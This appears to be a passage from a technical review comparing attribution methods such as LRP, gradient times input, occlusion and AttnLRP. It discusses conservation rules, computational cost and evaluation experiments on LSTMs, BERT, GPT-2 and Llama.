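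Products and quotients cause most of the failures of conservation. If u and v are complete functions of the input, the terms for a product u × v, such as a gate times a signal, sum to twice the output. For a quotient u / v, the terms through u sum to u / v and those through v sum to −u / v, so the total is zero. LayerNorm is a quotient of this kind, except that ε makes its denominator slightly incomplete.

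The correction changes only the derivatives in the backward pass. For a product uv of two complete functions u and v, the program multiplies the derivatives through u by a and those through v by b, where a + b = 1. The total is then a × uv + b × uv = uv. If only one of the functions is complete, the program gives the derivatives through that function a weight of 1 and treats the other function as a constant.

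LibraGrad treats the attention weights, the LayerNorm divisor and the multiplier inside GELU as constants. It uses a = b = ½ for SwiGLU, a product of two branches in the feed-forward blocks of Llama and many other recent models. Any other a and b that add up to 1 would give the right total too. Together, these rules make the whole transformer complete.

| Part of the transformer | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
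|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm divisor | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention weights times values | All to the values | Half each | All to the values |
| Softmax | Gets no relevance | Gradient times input | Gets no relevance |
| GELU and similar functions | Ordinary derivative | All passed on | All passed on |
| Product of two branches | No separate rule | Half each | Half each |

Even in a complete network, the input scores may not add up to the prediction, because the bias terms account for part of it. Mehri and colleagues get their best results by combining the correction with FullGrad+, which adds the input scores from every layer to the bias terms. Each layer's scores already account for the prediction, apart from biases, so this sum counts the prediction roughly once per layer. The scores they recommend therefore do not conserve the prediction, although they use conservation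 to correct the derivatives.

### The same number of passes, different running times

All of these corrected methods need one forward and one backward pass, but the running time depends heavily on the implementation. The original AttnLRP program computes the relevances explicitly at each layer. Arras and colleagues replaced this with gradient times input, holding half of each product constant and leaving the softmax unchanged. The scores are the same in principle, but the calculation was 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters.

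Someone still has to find where to insert the constants in each model's code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which defines relevance rules for elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Automatic differentiation software already records every model as a graph of such operations. With rules for 47 kinds of operation, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 text, image and sound models, without model-specific code.

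The graph stores only the values that derivatives require. The derivatives of a + b are both 1, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but a relevance rule needs both values to divide the sum's relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division with a placeholder called a "promise". It follows the graph further down until it finds stored values, recomputes a and b from them, and then carries out the postponed steps. No two promises cover the same stretch of the graph, so the recomputation adds at most about one forward pass. Gradient times input avoids the problem because it multiplies by the input values only at the end.

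Lee and Millan Arias measured the overhead on an image transformer, ViT-B/16. DynamicLRP ran at 9.74 iterations per second, compared with 6.02 for the existing AttnLRP software and 59.89 for plain gradient times input. Its peak memory use was 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 0.96 for AttnLRP and 2.1 for gradient times input. On VGG16, an older image network, DynamicLRP ran at 21.79 iterations per second, slower than a specialised LRP program at 29.41. So two methods with the same number of passes can differ sixfold in speed. The explicit bookkeeping probably causes the difference, rather than conservation itself, because the corrected method of Ali and colleagues was faster than gradient times input.

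The rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for addition is also questionable, because it divides the relevance in proportion to absolute values, which loses the signs. When a = 3 and b = −1 are added, this rule splits a relevance of 2 into 1.5 and 0.5, while the epsilon rule would split it into 3 and −1.

ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues compare with LRP, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. It divides the raw score of the predicted token among the attention and feed-forward blocks, then traces only the attention blocks' shares back to the words. The shares add up to the raw score only if they include those of the feed-forward blocks, which the method doesn't assign to any word.

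Language models usually give answers of several tokens, which one backward pass can explain together. Achtibat and colleagues start the pass from the raw scores of all the answer's tokens at once, which gives the sum of the tokens' separate explanations. The word scores then add up to the sum of those raw scores, apart from the leaks. The number of passes therefore doesn't depend on the length of the prompt or the answer, whereas even the forms of leave-one-out that use less compute usually need more passes for longer prompts.

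*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies the errors of language models by mapping the routes that relevance takes between the input and the output. This takes more than a single pass, because each hidden vector in a layer needs its own backward calculation to find how much relevance it passes to each vector in the layer below. The paper reduces the time by running many of these calculations in one batch and dropping vectors with little relevance.

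### Scoring internal components

To find which attention heads or feed-forward blocks produced a prediction, researchers can likewise either rerun the model or use a backward pass. Activation patching replaces one component's output with its output on a second prompt and reruns the model, so it takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each component's output by the derivative of the result with respect to that output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces this derivative with the corresponding LRP coefficient, computed mostly with the rules described above. The paper tests the estimates on 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives another an object and the model has to name the recipient. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation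 with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary derivatives. RelP and CD-T both need suitable comparison texts, but CD-T runs a separate decomposition for each head.

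## Experiments that compare the methods

A user could choose a method from the 2019 overview alone if conservation or extra computation made scores more accurate. Testing whether either does requires a standard of accuracy that is independent of the methods. Researchers have used arithmetic tasks with known answers, the effect of deleting high-scoring words, sentences in which grammar determines the decisive word, and words that people have marked as important.

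### Two numbers to add or subtract

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. Each position holds a pair of numbers, one of which is zero. At two positions the nonzero number is in the first slot, and the network has to add these two numbers or subtract the later one from the earlier one. At all other positions the nonzero number is in the second slot and doesn't matter. Older versions of the task used markers to point out the two numbers, but it is unclear what attribution score a marker should get.

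Each task had 50 networks, trained on sequences of 4 to 10 positions and tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. All were very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so for subtraction the first number n_a should score n_a and the second number n_b should score −n_b. The correlation between score and number should then be 100% for the first and −100% for the second. For addition, both correlations should be 100%.

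| Method | Addition: correlation with first and second number | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number | Subtraction: share of the scores on the two numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient times input | 100.0 and 100.0 | 97.9 and −98.8 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 100.0 and 100.0 | 99.0 and −69.0 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0 and 100.0 | −25.9 and −50.0 | 49% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 100.0 and 100.0 | 98.5 and −99.3 | 99% |
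| LRP, half each | 29.0 and 51.5 | 7.7 and −28.9 | 42% |
| LRP, proportional in absolute value | 7.0 and 12.4 | 1.2 and −23.0 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 and 10.1 | 3.1 and −8.4 | 15% |

The last column of the table ignores signs. The table omits the plain gradient, which did poorly. The derivative of n_a + n_b with respect to n_a is always 1, so its square can't vary with n_a.

Four methods pass the addition task, which a network can do without tracking the order of the numbers. For subtraction, the network needs its gates to track which number came first. Only gradient times input and the signal-takes-all version of LRP pass both tasks.

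Occlusion gives three quarters of its scores to irrelevant positions. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks handle occluded inputs poorly because the training inputs always contained two relevant numbers. Zeroing an irrelevant position also creates an unfamiliar input, since no training pair consisted of two zeros. For contextual decomposition (CD), they suspect that saturated gates make its splitting of the activation functions inaccurate. CD may also do poorly because it leaves joint effects out of the word scores, and the second number counts negatively only because another number came before it. CD's results also varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the first number.

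Gradient times input depends only on how the network behaves near the actual sequence, which resembles the training data. The task also suits the method because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. Passing this test is therefore little evidence that the method works on networks that saturate.

In a companion chapter, Arras and colleagues report that the result for signal-takes-all LRP gets worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. This rule gives gates no relevance, and they suspect that the larger network also uses its gates to store the numbers' values.

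### Deleting words from film reviews

In their second experiment, Arras and colleagues used the five-class sentiment network, which classifies 46.3% of full sentences correctly. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and scored every word for the true class. They deleted one, two or three words from the correctly classified sentences, starting with the highest-scoring words, and measured how far accuracy fell. For the misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy rose.

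They put the results on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words by probability-based occlusion:

| Method | Highest scores first, correctly classified sentences | Lowest scores first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
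| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, proportional in absolute value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations reach 16 points in the first column and 5 in the second, so the values from 92 to 100 in the first column are effectively tied. In the chapter, extending the test to five deleted words gives much the same order.

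This test favours occlusion because the test and the method both remove words and record the change in the prediction. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this, and therefore chose probability-based occlusion as the upper reference. The high result for signal-takes-all LRP is more informative because that method never reruns the network on an altered sentence.

The two forms of occlusion differ widely in the second column. Accuracy depends on whether the true class scores higher than the other classes, but raw-score occlusion measures only the change in the true class's score. Suppose "positive" is correct and scores 2, while "neutral" scores 3. If deleting a word lowers "neutral" to 1 and leaves "positive" at 2, the classification becomes correct. Raw-score occlusion gives the word a score of zero, so the test wouldn't delete it early. With only these two classes, the probability of "positive"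 rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so probability-based occlusion gives the word −0.46. All the other methods in the table explain the raw score of a single class, so they share raw-score occlusion's limitation.

The plain gradient does worse than random in the second column because it gives its lowest scores to filler words, and deleting those words rarely corrects a mistake.

Arras and colleagues also built a vector for each sentence by multiplying the word embeddings by their scores and adding up the results. In a two-dimensional plot, the LRP vectors separated the five sentiment classes most clearly, judged by eye. This is weak evidence about the scores because they were computed for the true class, so the vectors already contain information about the correct answer. LRP and gradient times input could also weight each number in a word's embedding separately, whereas occlusion and CD gave only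 one weight per word.

Finally, they used signal-takes-all LRP to score the words in particular phrases. In 347 phrases like "very good", the scores for the class "very positive" averaged 1.1 for the intensifier and 4.5 for the adjective. In 1,745 phrases like "not very good", the scores for "negative" averaged 2.7 for the negation, −0.3 for the intensifier and −2.0 for the adjective. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the scores suggest that "never" did not affect this prediction, although it did affect the prediction for "never engages us". These patterns are plausible, but there are no known correct scores to check them against.

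### Conservation and accuracy can come apart

Three of the four LRP product rules conserve relevance at every product but fail both experiments. The scores from gradient times input need not add up to a fixed total, but the method passes the arithmetic test and beats those three rules on the film reviews. In these experiments, conserving relevance is not enough to make scores accurate, and a method can do well without guaranteeing conservation.

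The failing rules lose some relevance to the biases inside the gates, so their word scores may not add up exactly. This can't explain the failure, because the last column of the arithmetic table compares only the positions in the sequence with one another. In that column, the two proportional rules put 15% of their scores on the two numbers that matter, which is about what two positions out of 13 or 14 would get if every position scored the same.

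One such method gives every word the score f(x)/T, so each word of a 20-word review with a prediction of 3 scores 0.15. This takes one forward pass and conserves the prediction exactly, but contains no information about individual words. On the subtraction task, its correlations would be about 71% and −71%, because n_a − n_b is correlated with both numbers. Those figures are closer to the ideal than CD's for both numbers, and slightly closer than occlusion's for the second. The correlations in the arithmetic test are therefore easier to achieve than they look, and the share of the scores assigned to the two numbers is the more demanding measure.

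The paper that introduced LRP already contained a bad rule that conserves the total but gives every input a score of the same sign. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analyses a rule that is used in practice, mostly on image networks. The rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the positive terms and ignores the negative ones. Each layer therefore passes relevance down through a matrix of non-negative fractions, and the product of many such matrices gives a result that hardly depends on where the relevance started.

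Two units per layer are enough to show this. Suppose that the first unit of every layer passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. For one class all the relevance starts at the first unit, and for another class it all starts at the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance for one class | Relevance for the other class |
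|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Both totals stay at 1 throughout, but after five layers the explanations for the two classes are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues found almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" in VGG-16, a real image network. A rule needs negative terms to avoid this convergence, but they are not always enough. A variant that gives positive terms twice the weight of negative ones still converged in the tests. Sixt and colleagues exempt the epsilon rule without a stabiliser from their proof because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. The proof therefore doesn't count against the LRP rules for text described here.

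Conservation is still useful, partly because it fixes the scale of the scores. The film-review test can't measure scale because it uses the scores only to rank the words, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result. The arithmetic test does measure scale, by comparing the sum of the two numbers' scores with the prediction. For addition, the mean squared error is 0.000002 for signal-takes-all LRP, 0.0024 for gradient times input, and between 1.1 and 1.3 for the other three product rules. A method that gave both numbers a score of zero would have an error of about 1.2.

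Checking conservation can also help find faulty rules. Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on an LSTM using ordinary derivatives at the products, which breaks conservation, and it did worse than occlusion and gradient times input. With the signal-takes-all rule, LRP did better than both in most later tests on LSTMs. Those tests also differed in other ways, so the results suggest but don't establish that the change of rule caused the improvement.

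### Tests by other research groups

Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek co-wrote both the 2019 comparison and the paper that introduced LRP. With Leila Arras and Grégoire Montavon, they had also proposed the signal-takes-all rule. Results from groups without a stake in either are therefore useful.

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) objected to deleting words because it produces broken sentences, and they designed two tests that avoid deletion. In the first, they shuffled sentences from many documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each group by topic. If the network assigns a mixed document to the topic "electronics", the word with the highest attribution score should come from a sentence about electronics. In the second test, a network reads a sentence up to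 the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. The highest-scoring word should be the subject.

They tested five kinds of network. These are the percentages of hits for the LSTM:

| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Words marked by a person | Subject of the verb |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 |
| Gradient | 67 | 25 | 7 | 63 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 |
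| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 85 | 60 | 21 | 78 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 |
| Occlusion, seven words at a time | 93 | 74 | 43 | 63 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, runs the network on 3,000 random extracts of up to six words and fits a linear model to the results. It does best or ties for best on the first three tests. On the fourth, it barely beats the strategy of always choosing the last word before the verb, which is right 66% of the time. A six-word extract often doesn't contain both the subject and the end of the sentence.

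Signal-takes-all LRP scores near the top in every column and needs a single backward pass. Integrated gradients also conserves its total, but it improves on gradient times input by only 1 to 7 points while taking 50 times as much computation. Removing seven words at a time helps occlusion on Yelp, where several words often express the same opinion, but harms it on grammar. More computation helped in some tests, but no method that uses a lot of it was reliable across all four.

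In theory, LRP and gradient times input should agree for networks that use ReLU. The convolutional networks used ReLU, and the two methods did have the same accuracy on them, to the nearest percentage point, in all three tests (86%, 89% and 79%).

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that their standards are imperfect. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is as good a clue to a plural verb as the subject. They tested the older cell decomposition but not contextual decomposition.

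Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, come to a very different ranking. They compared gradient methods, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME on three kinds of network, but not LRP or CD. In one of their tests, they masked 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, highest scores first, and computed the area under the resulting performance curve. A low value means that performance collapsed early. These are the results for the LSTM:

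| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, length of the vector | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean of the products | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Gradient times input, length of the vector of products | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Occlusion | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

The random figures also occur with models other than the LSTM. The third row takes the mean of each word's products, which gives the same ranking as their sum because every sum is divided by the same number. It is therefore the usual version of gradient times input. The fourth row does much better. It takes the length of the vector of products, which removes the signs and any meaningful total. The mean may do worse because positive and negative products cancel. This is more likely than Atanasova and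 colleagues' suggestion that averaging so many values smooths out their differences, since averaging doesn't change the ranking given by the sum.

Sampled Shapley values conserve the prediction by construction and take far more computation than the gradient, but they do worse than the gradient in all three columns, perhaps because they rely on texts with many missing words.

The results of this study and the 2019 comparison differ most for occlusion and the plain gradient. This may be partly because Arras and colleagues deleted at most three words, whereas masking 10% of an 835-token film review removes more than 80 tokens. Occlusion scores predict the effect of removing one word better than the effect of removing dozens. But occlusion also did poorly on the sentence pairs, which average only 27 tokens. The two studies used different networks, datasets and ways of removing words, so their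 results don't isolate the cause.

Atanasova and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked. For BERT on the sentence pairs, the average precision was 62% for the length version of gradient times input, 54% for occlusion, 36% for the mean version and 30% for random scores. However, agreement with people is a doubtful standard for these scores. In Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup data, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. The name is therefore a useful clue to the topic, and LRP marked it as relevant, but the human annotator didn't.

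The slower methods did best on one of the five tests in the Copenhagen study. The network's confidence was easiest to predict from the scores given by occlusion, Shapley values and LIME. This is unsurprising, since all three derive their scores from changes in the network's output.

The study also reports the computation each method needed. The absolute figures are far too small to be counts of single operations in a model of BERT's size, but the ratios are informative. This table shows how many times as much computation each method took as the gradient:

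| Texts | Average tokens | Occlusion, BERT | Occlusion, LSTM | Sampled Shapley values, BERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tweets | 20.5 | 12 | 34 | 262 |
| Sentence pairs | 27.4 | 12 | 48 | 330 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 122 | 384 | 4,532 |

Based on the number of passes, the ratio for occlusion should be about T/2, or 10, 14 and 417. The measured ratios for BERT on short texts and for the LSTM on film reviews are close to these values. BERT's ratio for the reviews is lower because its input is limited to 512 tokens. The LSTM's ratios for short texts are about three times the predicted values, so counting passes gives the right order of magnitude but not the exact ratio.

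### Finding the subject in a transformer

In their 2025 paper on transformers, Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to compare five methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They took about 29,000 natural sentences and explained the difference between the raw scores of the singular and plural verb forms. A grammar-parsing program identified the subject. They counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, using only sentences for which the model chose the correct verb form:

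| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random scores | 8% | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| Gradient | 78% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 21% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 69% | 56% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
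| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |

The last method wasn't available for BERT. All five methods take two passes through the network, so they need roughly the same amount of computation, but their hit rates on GPT-2 small range from 26% to 87%.

Conservation predicts how well a method performs better here than in the LSTM experiments, but still only roughly. Gradient times input does no better than chance on GPT-2 small. Its attributions also add up to far less than the prediction in these models, because the last normalisation layer cancels nearly all of the total. The methods that correct this find the subject far more often. However, AttnLRP loses relevance at every softmax and still beats the version of LRP with constant attention weights, which loses none there, on both BERT and both Llama models. On BERT base, the plain gradient performs as well as AttnLRP, although it doesn't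 conserve the prediction.

Arras and colleagues can't explain why the best method depends on the model family, even though the families have such similar components. A user who switches from GPT-2 to Llama can't assume that the same method will still be the best.

The results also depend on the measure. Across all methods and models, at most 41% of the total positive relevance fell on the subject. Another measure requires a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. On that measure, gradient times input came first for every model with 50% to 61%, but random scores reach 50%. The researchers conclude that this measure makes a wrong assumption about the signs of the scores.

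Mistakes in the answer key also affect the results. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit treated the first subject in each sentence as the right one, even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised the method's result on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that the subject always gets the highest score. The new key relies on automatic parsing, which still makes some errors.

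### Relevance propagation compared with leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, treat the effect of removing a token as the standard and ask how well a single backward pass reproduces it. They begin with a product of three numbers, x1 × x2 × x3, at the values 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24. AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half the relevance, so the scores depend on how the program groups the multiplication:

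| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (x1 × x2) × x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x1 × (x2 × x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both groupings compute the same function and conserve the same total, but they give the largest attribution to different inputs. If the program treated all three factors as one product, an equal split would give each factor 8. Leave-one-out depends only on what the function computes, so the grouping does not affect it.

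To see whether this matters in a trained network, You et al. built two small attention networks without a softmax that recognise handwritten digits. The networks were equivalent, with the same weights, and differed only in the order in which they multiplied queries, keys and values. Their AttnLRP scores should therefore have had a correlation of 1, but the correlation was 0.79. The correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out scores was about 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these also agreed poorly with leave-one-out, with a correlation of −0.37.

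Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. You and colleagues therefore tested BERT separately, on short film reviews from SST and long ones from IMDB. Besides the correlation with leave-one-out, they measured how much better the prediction holds up when the lowest-scoring tokens go first than when the highest-scoring ones do:

| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Deletion test, short reviews | Deletion test, long reviews |
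|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On short reviews, holding the attention weights constant more than doubles the correlation. You et al. conclude that sending relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. Switching off this step in one layer at a time improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers. They offer two explanations. First, a softmax spreads its weight evenly when there is no evidence, and AttnLRP can attribute this default to the input. Second, the rule approximates the softmax by its slope at the current input, which poorly predicts the large change that removing a token can cause.

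LRP may be accurate despite the low correlations. In the three-number example, the leave-one-out scores add up to 72, so no method that conserves the output of 24 can reproduce them. The same mismatch can arise wherever words interact. You et al. also note that masking a token may create an unfamiliar input. Bastings and Filippova raise the same objection to every test that erases words, including the deletion test in the last two columns.

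Leave-one-out is no longer the best method in that test, which removes many tokens in succession. On long reviews, both versions of LRP score more than twice as high as leave-one-out, although leave-one-out takes a separate forward pass for every token. Integrated gradients also takes more computation than LRP and conserves the change from its baseline, but it comes last on both sets of reviews.
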